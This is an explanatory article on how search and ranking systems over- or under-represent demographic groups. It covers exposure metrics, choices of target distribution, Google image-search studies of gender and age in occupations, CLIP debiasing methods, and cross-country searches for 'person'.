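# Demographic bias in search and ranking systems: how majority groups are favoured and how this is measured

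## What it means for a search system to favour a majority group

A search system has demographic bias when its results systematically over- or under-represent groups of people, such as men, older people or supporters of one political camp. The system picks a few items from a collection that may hold billions, and most people look only at the top results. Even a small bias can therefore affect which authors find readers, who appears in pictures of a profession and which applicants a recruiter calls. The bias often favours groups that already dominate the collection. Researchers have looked for it in Google image search for occupations, in tools for finding job candidates and in the retrieval step of AI assistants, where a program fetches documents before a language model writes an answer.

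*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021) uses "bias" for a fact about a system, its consistent departure from some reference point, and "fairness" for a moral or legal judgement about how the system treats people. Some biases are harmless or even useful, such as favouring nearby places when someone searches for "restaurants". To measure a bias towards a majority group, a researcher has to sort the items into groups, count what each group receives and compare the counts with a reference point. Most of the disagreement is about which reference point to use.

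### From a query to a ranking

A search system searches a corpus, which is a collection of web pages, images, profiles or text passages. When a person enters a query, the system returns a ranking, which is a list of items ordered by relevance score, highest first. Relevance is how well an item answers the query. Human judges can rate it directly, or the system's operators can infer it from records such as clicks and purchases.

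The standard way to score items by the words they share with the query is a formula from the 1990s called BM25. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*, give it as

$$\text{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q\cap D}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ that occur in both the query $Q$ and the document $D$. $\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rarer words. It equals $\log\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$, where $N$ is the number of documents in the corpus and $n$ is the number that contain the word. With the natural logarithm, a word found in one document out of ten thousand gets a weight of about 8.8, and a word found in half of them gets zero. The fraction grows with $f_t$, the number of times the word occurs in the document, but it levels off, so a twentieth repetition adds very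 little. The term with $|D|$, the document's length, and avgdl, the average length, keeps long documents from scoring higher merely because they contain more words. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ set the strength of these two effects.

The BM25 ranking formula can favour a group even though it doesn't refer to gender, age or politics, because people describe different groups in different words. For example, a plain word match for "chairman" adds nothing to the score of a page that contains only "chairwoman".

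A dense retriever compares meanings instead. A neural network turns the query and every item into embeddings, which are lists of numbers chosen so that similar meanings lie close together. The retriever then returns the items whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. *ASRank* (2025) describes DPR, a well-known dense retriever that learns from questions people have paired with suitable passages, and others that learn without such pairs. A dense retriever can match "chairman" to "chairwoman", but it can also pick up any association between words and groups in its training text.

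Large systems usually work in two stages. A fast retriever, such as BM25 or a dense model, cuts the corpus down to several hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower, more accurate reranker then processes each candidate together with the query and puts the candidates in their final order. If the retriever dropped most of the items from some group, the reranker can't bring them back, because it only processes the candidates the retriever passed on.

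Mean reciprocal rank is one of two scores for ranking quality that recur throughout research on search. For each query, it divides 1 by the position of the first relevant item, then averages the results over all queries. If the first relevant items for three queries are at positions 1, 2 and 4, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.58. The score ignores everything below the first relevant item, so it suits questions with one correct answer.

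Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, takes in the whole list or its top part. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, write the unnormalised version, for a single user, as

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{i}\frac{2^{rel_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $rel_i$ is the relevance grade of the item at position $i$. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a query has two relevant items, both of grade 1, and a system puts them at positions 1 and 3. The DCG is 1.5, the best possible is 1.63, and nDCG is 0.92.

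Neither score takes group membership into account. Swapping two items with the same relevance grade doesn't change nDCG, even if the swap moves a woman from tenth place to first. Designers can therefore optimise nDCG without noticing which group their system tends to rank higher among items with equal grades.

### Majorities in the corpus and in the population

A group attribute is the characteristic by which a study sorts people or items, such as gender, age or political attitude. The majority group is the one with the largest share of the corpus, which may not be the largest group in the population. Women are about half of the population but a minority in many corpora. Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of a job-search collection in which most of the candidates are men. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues, 2019)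 cites a ratio of about 9.5 women to 1 man among certified nurses in the United States, so women would probably be the majority group in a search through nurses' CVs.

Papers on ranking often refer to a "protected" group, which can also be the majority. Anti-discrimination law protects women in nursing, for example, although most nurses are women. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026) nevertheless treats "protected" and "minority" as the same thing.

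Sorting people into groups can introduce errors. Many studies allow an attribute only two values, and many infer gender from first names or photographs. Ekstrand and colleagues advise against such inference because it is error-prone and takes the decision about identity away from the person. Fang, Singh and Tao (2024) point out in *Fairness in Search Systems* that companies often hold no demographic records, for legal or privacy reasons. An outside researcher may then have to guess roughly which group people belong to or leave the bias unmeasured.

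A group attribute can describe the people in the results or the people who search. Those in the results may be job candidates or authors, who lose interviews or readers when the system ranks them low or leaves them out. People shown in photographs may lose nothing directly, but a skewed set of pictures can lead viewers to think a profession belongs to one sex. Searchers are harmed when the system answers their queries less well than other people's. To detect this, researchers calculate a quality score such as nDCG separately for each group of users, as *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) does for recommendations written by language models.

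The remedies differ as well. Moving one candidate up a ranking moves another down, whereas better answers for one searcher usually take nothing away from anyone else. Ekstrand and colleagues caution against closing a gap between groups of searchers by making the better results worse. A ranking can also treat candidates fairly over time, since one who is fifth today can be first tomorrow. But someone who looks up pictures of chief executives once sees a single page, and showing a balanced page to the next person does not correct the first person's impression.

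### Representation and exposure

The simplest measure of what a group receives is representation, its share of the items returned, regardless of order. Exposure is its share of users' attention, with higher positions counting for more. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) explains a position's weight as the fraction of users who examine an item there. Researchers seldom know that fraction, so many use the discount from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which gives position $i$ the weight $1/\log_2(i+1)$. A group's exposure is then the sum of the weights at its positions, divided by the sum of all the weights.

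For example, a page has ten results, three of them by women. The weights for positions 1 to 10 are 1, 0.631, 0.500, 0.431, 0.387, 0.356, 0.333, 0.315, 0.301 and 0.289, which add up to about 4.54.

| Positions held by women | Representation | Sum of weights | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9 and 10 | 30% | 0.905 | 20% |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 30% | 1.333 | 29% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 30% | 2.131 | 47% |

These pages all have the same item counts, but the women on the last page receive more than twice as much exposure as those on the first.

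These weights are an assumption, however, and Sapiezynski and colleagues argue that logarithmic weights are a poor choice because they fall too slowly down the ranking. In a list of 100 results, they give the last eight together more attention than the first. The paper cites an estimate that the top Google result draws about 30% of all clicks and the first page about 90%, so about a third of first-page clicks go to the top result. In the ten-result example, logarithmic weights give the top result 22% of the attention.

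If each position instead gets 70% of the attention of the one above it, women at positions 8, 9 and 10 receive 6% of exposure, and women at positions 2, 5 and 8 receive 32%. If 30% is the fair share, the second arrangement gives women slightly too little exposure under the logarithmic curve and slightly too much under this steeper one. Sapiezynski and colleagues argue more generally that the same list can look biased for or against a group, depending on how people read it.

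Chance can also produce a lopsided page, so one such page is weak evidence of bias. If a system filled ten places at random from a corpus with 30% women, about 15% of its pages would show one woman or none. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a statistical test that checks the top result, the top two, the top three and so on. At each length, it calculates how likely so few members of a group would be if the system had drawn results at random according to the fair shares. *hyperFA*IR* (2025) adapts this approach to small pools of candidates, where each person picked changes the mix of those who remain. Other studies average over many queries.

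### Four possible targets

A target distribution is the set of group shares that a measure treats as fair. Ekstrand and colleagues list the usual candidates: the groups' shares of the whole corpus, their shares of the items relevant to the query, their shares of society at large, and equal shares for every group.

Suppose a recruiter searches a site of engineers' profiles. Women make up half of the population, 20% of all the profiles on the site, and 30% of the profiles that fit the query. The system returns ten profiles, three of which belong to women.

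| Target distribution | Share it sets for women | A page with 30% women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the corpus | 20% | above the target |
| Share of the relevant items | 30% | on the target |
| Share of the population | 50% | below the target |
| Equal shares | 50% | below the target |

Whether a page favours one group also depends on what the researcher measures. If the three women are at positions 8, 9 and 10, their exposure is 20%, so by that measure the page meets the corpus target but misses the one based on relevant items. The targets based on population and on equal shares match in this example only because the two groups are about the same size. If one of two groups made up a tenth of the population, its targets would be 10% and 50%.

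Papers are often vague about which target they mean. *hyperFA*IR* describes a common principle as visibility in proportion to a group's share of the "overall population", and *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) refers to the "underlying population". Either phrase could mean the candidates or society. Sapiezynski and colleagues suggest that the average over the ranked list itself is often a reasonable estimate, but a measure that uses this average can detect bias only in the order of the items, not in how they were selected. The word "equal" can also be misleading. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* and *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) define demographic parity as equal average exposure for the groups. Under this definition, a group with 20% of the ranked items gets 20% of the exposure, so the target is proportional rather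 than an equal split.

The choice between targets depends largely on how far one trusts the relevance labels. Fang and colleagues describe two opposite assumptions. The first is that recorded qualifications and ratings reflect what people are really like, so each group's share of the relevant items is the natural target and any other would push better answers down the page. The second is that the groups are equally able and the recorded differences come from biased measurement, so a target based on those records repeats the injustice. Ekstrand and colleagues warn that trusting the labels can amount to "assuming away the problem". But distrusting them risks less useful results, since a recruiter who needs a welder gains nothing from a profile without welding experience.

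Some searches are not for hiring and have no obvious measure of merit. Singh and Joachims observe that a person who searches for pictures of a "CEO" may treat the results as a sample of the world and expect roughly the true proportion of women. Ekstrand and colleagues ask whether that proportion should come from the 500 largest American companies, all chief executives, or people in general, and whether the page should show who holds the job now or who could hold it. Giving groups equal shares avoids the need for population statistics, but it can be arbitrary. Fang and colleagues report Mitra's objection that giving left and right equal exposure reduces political debate to a single dimension and wrongly assumes that both ends deserve the same space. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* finds no clear criterion in the literature for choosing among the many fairness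 measures. Reporting the result against more than one target is probably the most useful practice.

### Copying, amplifying and reducing an imbalance

A system copies an imbalance when the majority group's share of the results equals its share in the reference point. It amplifies the imbalance when the share in the results is larger, and reduces it when the share is smaller. If the reference point is a corpus that is 70% men, a page of ten results copies the imbalance if it shows seven men, amplifies it if it shows nine and reduces it if it shows five.

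Whether a ranking reduces, copies or amplifies an imbalance depends on the reference point. On the engineers' site, a page with 70% men reduces the imbalance relative to the corpus (80% men), copies it relative to the relevant profiles (70%) and amplifies it relative to the population (50%). Saying that a search engine "amplifies bias" is therefore incomplete without a reference point. The usual choices are the corpus or the relevant items, because they separate what the ranking adds from what was already there. Copying an imbalance can still do harm, because it keeps a minority as scarce in the results as in the corpus, and people viewing the page can't tell whether the ranking or the corpus is responsible.

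Amplification can occur even when the difference between groups is small. Singh and Joachims give an example with six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, meaning that 80%, 79% and 78% of employers who issue the query would find them suitable. Three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so the group averages differ by 0.03. The classic ranking rule sorts by probability of relevance, which puts all the men above all the women. With the logarithmic weights, the average exposure is 0.71 for a man and 0.39 for a woman. Singh and Joachims call this 30% less exposure, which is close to the absolute difference of 0.32, but relative to the men's average, the women get 45% less. If the page had room for only three applicants, no women would appear, although they are half of the candidates.

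The men's slight lead may come from 3% of employers being biased against women, according to a footnote. If so, the bias of those few employers would determine the order that every employer sees.

### Where bias enters

The ranking rule is only one source of the problem. Fang and colleagues trace biases through the whole life of a search system, and five entry points matter most for demographic groups:

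- Programs that collect web pages for the corpus favour popular and well-linked sites, so new or little-known sites, and the people behind them, may be missing from the start.
- Relevance labels carry the preferences of the people who judged the items or whose past choices supplied the labels.
- Pretrained embeddings absorb stereotypes from their training text, such as a link between "man" and "programmer" and between "woman" and "homemaker".
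- Users click on the top results partly because they are at the top, so clicks overstate the relevance of whatever the system already ranked high.
- People tend to word a query in line with what they already believe, which steers the system towards items that agree with them.

Several of these can act at once, and clicks connect them in a feedback loop. Items that start near the top collect more clicks, the system learns from those clicks, and the items stay near the top. A small initial lead for one group can therefore grow even if the items themselves do not change. Fixing one stage does not guarantee a fair result, since a later stage can bring the imbalance back. For example, a balanced corpus does not help much if the embeddings still place one group's items further from the query.

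## Google image search for occupations

Occupations are convenient for measuring bias in image search because governments publish how many women and men do each job. A researcher can search for "plumber", count the women in the results and compare their share with labour statistics, which serve as the target distribution. Researchers can't use Google's index as the target, because nobody outside Google knows what share of its plumber pictures show women. These studies can therefore show that results differ from the workforce, but seldom whether the ranking or the supply of pictures causes the difference.

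### Exaggeration and under-representation

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) began research on the subject with *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. In late July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations, and three paid online workers labelled each picture. They dropped every occupation whose pictures gave unreliable counts. Pictures of firefighters were often dark silhouettes, those for "hairdresser" mixed stylists with clients, "dishwasher" brought up machines, and "baker" brought up people with the surname Baker. The mix of women and men in the remaining 45 occupations did not differ significantly from that of all 535 in the US labour statistics.

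Kay and colleagues looked for two patterns. Systematic under-representation means that women make up a smaller share of the results than of the workforce, whatever the job. Stereotype exaggeration means that the results overstate the share of whichever gender is the majority in a job. An average over all jobs can hide exaggeration, because a surplus of men in the results for some jobs offsets a surplus of women in others.

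To tell the patterns apart, they fitted a curve. If $p$ is the share of women in an occupation and $s$ their share of the pictures, the model amounts to

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=a+b\,(p-0.5)$$

For a job with equal numbers of women and men, the last term is zero, so $a$ alone measures under-representation. The estimate of $a$ was −0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to −0.07. This means women make up about 43.5% of the image results when they are 50% of the workforce. Kay and colleagues report this share as "about 45%", with an interval from 38.9% to 48.2%.

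The slope $b$ produces the exaggeration. With an illustrative slope of 6, a job with 25% women would show about 15% in the results, and a job with 75% women would show about 78%. In male-dominated jobs the two effects add up, and in female-dominated jobs they nearly cancel. Kay and colleagues found this pattern in the real results, where male-dominated jobs looked more male than they were, while female-dominated jobs looked roughly right.

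The evidence for exaggeration is weaker than the evidence for under-representation. It depends on the curve fitting better than an alternative that uses the log odds of $p$ instead of $p$, and the difference in fit just missed the usual threshold for significance (p-value = 0.06). The comparison is also imperfect because the alternative can push shares towards the extremes too, if its slope is greater than 1.

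For individual jobs, the gap could be much larger than the average. The University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a news article about the study, reports that women made up 11% of the top 100 results for "CEO", compared with 27% of American CEOs.

### How viewers judge the results

Results can also be biased in how they show people. Kay and colleagues asked workers to rate the top eight pictures of each gender for each job. The workers rated people whose gender was common in the occupation as more professional, competent and trustworthy, and as less inappropriate or provocative. The researchers call the opposite pattern, for people whose gender was uncommon in the occupation, the "sexy construction worker problem", because many pictures of women in construction were sexualised caricatures. The ratings don't show whether the pictures that went against stereotype were worse or the raters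 only found them less fitting.

In another experiment, researchers showed participants pages of eight pictures for a job and varied the mix of women and men. Each participant picked one picture to illustrate the job in a business presentation and rated the page from 1 to 5. People tended to pick the gender that was more common in the job, and they gave higher ratings to pages that matched the stereotype. For an evenly split job, all-male and all-female pages got similar ratings, so people didn't favour men as such. A search engine that learns from clicks would probably learn these preferences too.

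Kay and colleagues also tested whether a page changes what people believe about a job. Participants estimated the share of women in an occupation, waited two weeks, looked at an altered page and estimated again. The fitted relation, with all shares between 0 and 1, was

$$\text{new estimate}=0.074+0.803\times\text{old estimate}+0.070\times\text{share of women on the page}$$

The weight of 0.070 means that replacing an all-male page with an all-female one would raise the estimate by 7 percentage points. Raising the share of female CEOs on the page from 11% to 27% would raise it by about one point. The researchers summarise the effect as a shift of about 7%, and later papers repeat the figure, but it applies only to the change from an all-male to an all-female page. People's first estimates were also quite accurate, accounting for about 72% of the variation in the real shares. The effect of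 one page is therefore small, and the experiment measured it immediately after viewing. Kay and colleagues cite older research about television to suggest that years of similar pages could have a larger effect.

The researchers took no position on what a search engine should show. Matching the gender balance of the workforce would require only small changes to most results pages and would hardly affect perceived quality. They thought that showing equal shares of men and women would probably lower quality ratings at first, but that ratings might recover if people came to see the jobs as less gendered.

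### Later counts

Five years after those first downloads, the Pew Research Center repeated the count using a program instead of human labellers. *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (Lam, Broderick and colleagues, 2018) started with 239 occupations and dropped those whose pictures mostly showed something other than the workers, such as physical therapists' patients. In the remaining 105 occupations, men were 60% of the people in the pictures and 54% of the workers. Women's share of the pictures was below their share of the workforce in 57% of these occupations and above it in 42%.

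A few jobs accounted for much of the gap. In the ten jobs with the largest gaps, women's share of the pictures was on average 33 percentage points too low, compared with 12 points in the other 50 jobs where the pictures under-represented them. The Valley News report on the study highlighted bartenders, probation officers and medical scientists, whose pictures showed mostly men although most of the workers are women. Women made up 10% of the pictures of chief executives, almost the same as in 2013, but 28% of American chief executives. Lam and colleagues add that women led only 4.8% of the 500 largest American companies, so the pictures over-represent women if that figure is the benchmark.

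Their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that image search exaggerates stereotypes. One gender held at least 80% of the positions in 38% of the jobs, but only 21% of the search results were that one-sided. Women made up 2% of plumbers but 9% of the people in plumber pictures, and 6% of truck drivers but 15% of the people in truck driver pictures.

The method may explain part of this. On a sample of 996 real search images, the program labelled gender correctly 88% of the time. If it mislabelled 12% of the men and 12% of the women, a page with 2% women would appear to have 13.5%. That is more than the 9% reported for plumbers, so the two error rates can't both have been 12%, but mislabelling still makes pages that show mostly one gender look more mixed. Lam and colleagues also counted every person in a picture separately, so a plumber's customer could count as a plumber, whereas Kay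 and colleagues had kept only pictures that showed a single gender.

The Pew researchers also measured how soon women appear in the results. On average, the first woman was at position 3.7 and the first man at 2.0. Part of this gap comes from how many of the pictures show women, not from their order. If 40 of 100 pictures show women and the order is random, the first woman appears at about position 2.5 on average. If 10 do, she appears at about position 9. To show that the ranking itself places women lower, a study would have to compare their positions with those expected from a random order, given the share of women in each job's pictures. In a separate analysis of 18 countries, the first woman appeared at about position 16 for "CEO" and 13 for "professor", while the first man appeared at about 2 for both. There were no matching workforce figures for those countries.

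Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021) added race to the measurement in *An Image of Society*, which compared search results with the US workforce of 2020. For a job with 50% women, the results showed 42%. For a job with 22% people of colour, which is their share of the whole workforce, the results showed 16%. Relative to their share of the job, women were underrepresented by about a sixth and people of colour by more than a quarter. Metaxa and colleagues found little improvement since the study by Kay and colleagues.

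*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest count. In August 2020 the researchers collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories from WordNet, a database of English words. The categories included jobs and roles such as "neighbour" and "friend". Online workers, 6,392 in total, labelled the faces. Across the 685 occupations that the researchers could match with US labour statistics, the average occupation was 54% male in the statistics and 57.5% male in the Google images.

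| Study | Women in the results | Women in the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues, 2015 | about 45% | 50% |
| Lam and colleagues, 2018 | 40% | 46% |
| Metaxa and colleagues, 2021 | 42% | 50% |
| Guilbeault and colleagues, 2024 | 42.5% | 46% |

The 2015 and 2021 figures are estimates for an evenly split job, while the others are averages over many jobs, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, four teams using different lists of occupations and different labelling methods found gaps of about 4 to 8 points in the same direction. Systematic under-representation is therefore well established for American occupations in those years, but stereotype exaggeration is not.

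### Pictures compared with text

The word "amplify" in the title of the 2024 paper by Guilbeault and colleagues refers to a comparison of Google's images with text, public opinion and the workforce. The researchers didn't compare the images with the pictures that Google could have shown, so they didn't test whether its ranking adds to any imbalance already in those pictures. Google's images came mostly from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock photo websites, and the researchers think that the people who post and buy pictures cause part of the bias. They found similar patterns in pictures from Wikipedia and from IMDb, a film database. No search engine chose those pictures, so these findings concern online images in general.

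To measure gender in text, the team used word embeddings trained on more than 100 billion words from Google News. They calculated whether each category's embedding lay closer to words such as "he" and "man" or to words such as "she" and "woman". Image and text scores both ran from −1 (female) to 1 (male). Across the 2,986 categories with both scores, the average was 0.14 for images and 0.03 for text, and 62% of categories leaned male in images, compared with 56% in text.

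The two scales measure different things, however. An image score of 1 means that every face is male, whereas a text score of 1 means that the category has the strongest male association of any category, because the researchers rescaled the text scores to fit the data. The claim that male bias is more than four times as strong in images therefore depends on this scaling, although they report that other ways of scaling gave the same overall result.

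Their experiment avoids the problem because people labelled the text and the pictures in the same way. Of 450 recruits, 423 finished the task. People in one group each searched for pictures of 22 occupations from a list of 54 and uploaded one picture for each. Another group did the same with descriptions from Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men.

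The uploaded pictures were much more gendered than the descriptions, by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because a photograph of a doctor usually shows the doctor's gender, while a sentence can leave it out. The effect on ratings was smaller. Associations in the picture group were 0.06 stronger than in either of the other groups, which hardly differed from each other. "Model" was an extreme case, with a rating of −0.32 after people read text and −0.62 after they looked at pictures. A test of unconscious associations gave a result in the same direction, but the difference between pictures and text was not significant, and Guilbeault and colleagues treat that result as only suggestive.

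### Women who look younger than men

Image results can also misrepresent people in ways that gender shares do not measure, such as by age, even in ordinary searches. In *Perceptions in Pixels*, Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) collected 54,070 different image queries from 643 American users and repeated them on Google and Bing in August 2022. Fewer than 5% were open-ended searches for people, which did not name a person or specify a group, and over 30% of those were about fashion. In a labelled sample of 220 of these open-ended queries, there was no clear imbalance between women and men, but more than 80% of the images showed people who looked 40 or younger, while the median American is about 39. Around two-thirds of the images showed one of the three lightest skin tones on a ten-step scale.

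These findings suggest that the gender gap for occupations may not extend to all searches, although the sample was too small to rule out sizeable gaps in individual categories. For sports, the interval for the share of women was 19% to 48%.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, asked whether the preference for youth applies equally to women and men. They reused the Google images from August 2020 and the online workers' estimates of each face's age, which were grouped into seven brackets from 0–11 to 75 and over. They also analysed several existing collections of photographs, some of which include the subjects' real dates of birth. In all of them, women were younger than men on average.

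| Source of the images | Source of the ages | How much younger women are | What the finding concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 3,434 categories such as "doctor" | human labellers | 0.37 brackets | search results |
| Google, searches such as "female doctor" and "male doctor", 2,960 categories | human labellers | 0.29 brackets | search results |
| Google, searches for named celebrities | dates of birth | 5.35 years | mainly who becomes famous |
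| Wikipedia, 1,251 categories | human labellers | 0.71 brackets | online images |
| IMDb, celebrities | dates of birth | 6.5 years | online images |
| Wikipedia, celebrities | dates of birth | 3.27 years | online images |
| Faces from across the web | a program, with human checks | 5.12 years | online images |

The brackets have unequal widths, so gaps measured in brackets can't be converted into years. The celebrity collections show that the age gap is not only due to labellers guessing women's ages too low. But these collections probably reflect the entertainment industry, as the researchers also suspect, and are little evidence of how a search engine ranks pictures of accountants. Photographs from Flickr and news sites and videos from YouTube had a gap in the same direction. In one collection of celebrity videos, where the only age labels are "young" and "old", 33% of the women were labelled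 young, against 20% of the men.

Guilbeault and colleagues found no clear difference between the age distributions of women and men in the US workforce, so an image gap that shows women as younger does not seem to reflect real ages. Occupations with more women did not have younger workers either. In 2023, for example, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its median age was −0.05 across 594 occupations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

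The researchers could not compare individual occupations directly because the US government does not publish ages by gender for each one. Instead, they used five broad industries and matched 867 of the Google categories to them. In sales, natural resources and management, the age gap in Google's images was larger than in any year of the official data from 2019 to 2023. In sales, women were older than men in every year of the official data, but men were older in Google's images. The same reversal appeared in service and production jobs. The comparison is coarse, since an industry's average can hide large differences between its occupations, and it sets the apparent age of a face against a worker's true age. These limitations less easily explain a reversal than a difference in the size of the gap.

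The gap correlates only very weakly with a job's status, as rated by survey participants (0.08), and with its median earnings (0.11), although the researchers also report that it is largest for jobs with high status and pay. Status accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the gap.

Their experiment used live Google searches on 10 November 2023. They recruited 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in sex, age and ethnicity, and 459 completed the task. Participants in the image group searched for 22 of the same 54 occupations, uploaded a picture for each, labelled the person's gender and estimated the average age of people in that job. The control group searched for unrelated objects, then estimated the average age for the same occupations and gave the ideal age for a new employee and the gender they associated with each job.

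For the same occupation, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.46 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man. Compared with the control group, those who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower, and those who uploaded a picture of a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher. These two differences add up to only 2.39 years, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison used.

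A smaller figure is also preferable because participants were randomly assigned to search for occupations but chose their own pictures. Someone who already thought of nurses as young women could have picked a picture of a young woman and then given a low age, even if the picture had no effect on their answer. A more careful analysis allows for existing beliefs by comparing the image group with the control group. The control group gave ages 2.15 years lower for jobs they associated with women than for jobs they associated with men, and this gap was 0.84 years wider in the image group. That difference is probably the best estimate of the searches' effect, and it is statistically significant (p = 0.007).

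The evidence on hiring is less direct. Control participants, who had not looked at pictures of the jobs, named a higher ideal hiring age for jobs they associated with men, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 54 occupations. This correlation therefore reflects a belief they already held, not an effect of image search. The same paper also tested how ChatGPT writes and scores CVs, which belongs with bias in the search for job candidates.

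### Rebalancing image retrieval

Outside researchers can't change Google's ranking, so they test remedies on open models. One widely used model is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web. It turns pictures and text into embeddings in the same space, so a program can rank pictures by how close their embeddings are to that of the query.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, tested CLIP and an older model called SCAN on two collections of captioned photographs. They removed gender from the captions, turning "a man with a red helmet" into "a person with a red helmet", and used them as queries. For the top $K$ pictures they calculated

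$$\Delta_K=\frac{N_{\text{male}}-N_{\text{female}}}{N_{\text{male}}+N_{\text{female}}}$$

where the two counts cover pictures that show only men or only women. The value is 0 for an even split and 1 if all of these pictures show men. The target is equal shares, whatever the collection contains. Both models leaned towards men, who appeared in nearly 70% of the retrieved pictures in some tests.

Wang and colleagues score a whole model by averaging the signed values of $\Delta_K$ over all queries. This detects systematic under-representation but can miss stereotype exaggeration. A model that returned only men for "a person repairing a car" and only women for "a person holding a baby" would get a perfect score of 0. Averaging the absolute values as well would reveal the exaggeration.

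One of the remedies proposed by Wang and colleagues changes the training. Such a model learns by comparing a caption's own picture with a wrong one and moving the wrong one further from the caption. Most of the gendered pictures show men, so most of the wrong examples do too, and the researchers argue that this imbalance biases the model. For gender-neutral captions, they instead drew the wrong example from pictures of men half of the time and from pictures of women the other half. Used alone, this method lowered recall too much, meaning that the right picture appeared near the top less often, so they mixed it with ordinary training.

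The other remedy needs no new training, which is useful because CLIP is expensive to train. The researchers estimated how much information each of the 500 numbers in their CLIP embeddings carries about the gender of the people in a picture. They then deleted the 100 most informative numbers from the embeddings of both pictures and queries, and ranked the pictures by the remaining 400. Deleting more numbers removes more gender information but also more of what the model needs to find the right picture. Results may worsen most for searches that explicitly ask for a woman or a man. Both remedies significantly reduced the imbalance on both collections.

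Neither can correct an imbalance in the collection itself. *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* (Kong et al., 2023) distinguishes the bias a model acquires in training from the bias in the pictures it searches. If 80% of the suitable pictures show men, a model whose embeddings contain no gender information will still return men in about 80% of its results, reproducing the imbalance without amplifying it.

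Kong and colleagues balance the results after retrieval. Their method takes the similarity scores from an existing model, uses a second program to predict the gender of the people in each picture, and assembles a set of results with an even gender mix. This left much less bias than deleting gender-related numbers from the embeddings. But the method depends on the gender predictor, which can make errors, and an even mix in the set doesn't guarantee equal exposure.

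The loss of relevance depends on how far down the ranking the method has to reach. If one suitable picture in five shows a woman, a page with five women and five men draws on roughly the top 25 pictures. For a common occupation, the 25th picture may be nearly as good as the tenth. For a rare one, the system may run out of good pictures of women or fall back on the caricatures that Kay and colleagues found. The extra computation is easier to limit because, as Gleason and colleagues point out, a search engine needs such corrections only for the small share of queries that are open-ended searches for people.

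Recall is also an imperfect measure of what users would lose if results were balanced. In tests with captioned photographs, usually only the picture that the caption was written for counts as correct, even if another fits equally well. Recall can therefore overstate how much balancing worsens results. But it doesn't measure the preference for pages that match the stereotype, which Kay and colleagues measured. Users with that preference may rate a balanced page lower even when every picture on it fits the query.

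## Image search for people and politicians in different countries

Studies of occupations usually compare pictures with one country's labour statistics. Searches for "person" and for politicians allow comparisons between countries and have clearer targets. About half of all people are women, so pictures for "person" that match the population also show women and men in about equal shares. Parliaments publish lists of their members, so researchers can calculate exactly what share of the pictures should show women. As with occupations, these studies can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of which pictures are available.

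### Searches for "person"

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, asked whether Google shows more men in countries where women and men are less equal. They chose the search word "person" because many languages have separate words for male and female doctors, while a word like the Spanish "la persona" applies to everyone. In August 2021, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis searched for the word in each country's main language, using a VPN to appear to be in that country, and counted the women and men in the first 100 images. The VPN connection worked for 37 countries.

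Inequality was measured as 1 minus the Global Gender Gap Index, a World Economic Forum score that covers work, education, health and politics. A score of 1 means full parity, and Iceland had the highest score, 0.82. The correlation between a country's inequality and the share of men in its results was 0.47, so inequality accounts for about 22% of the variation in that share between countries. Three months later another assistant repeated the searches in 52 countries, and the correlation was 0.50. In that round men made up about 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey, half in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium.

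A single count is noisy. For the 30 countries in both rounds, the correlation between the August and November results was only 0.60. Noise tends to weaken a correlation, so the real link with inequality may be stronger than measured. However, searches in countries that share a language probably return many of the same pictures, so the 52 countries amount to fewer than 52 independent observations. The correlation also doesn't show that inequality causes search results to show more men, because unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways, such as wealth.

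Results also depend on the search engine. In *Representativeness and face-ism*, Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) searched for the English word "person" on four search engines in March 2021, using automated browsers in Britain and the United States. Google showed about as many women as men, Bing and the Russian engine Yandex showed mostly men, and the Chinese engine Baidu showed mostly women. These differences can't come from the searcher's society, because the browsers were in the same places. But when they searched Google for "intelligent person", about 70% of the pictures showed men.

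The link with national inequality does not hold for every query about people. In *Invisible in Search?*, Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025) searched for "Holocaust victim" and its plural from 35 countries. Women made up about 40% of the people pictured. This share varied little between countries and did not correlate significantly with the gender gap index. The same historical photographs may appear in many countries, which would limit the influence of present-day inequality.

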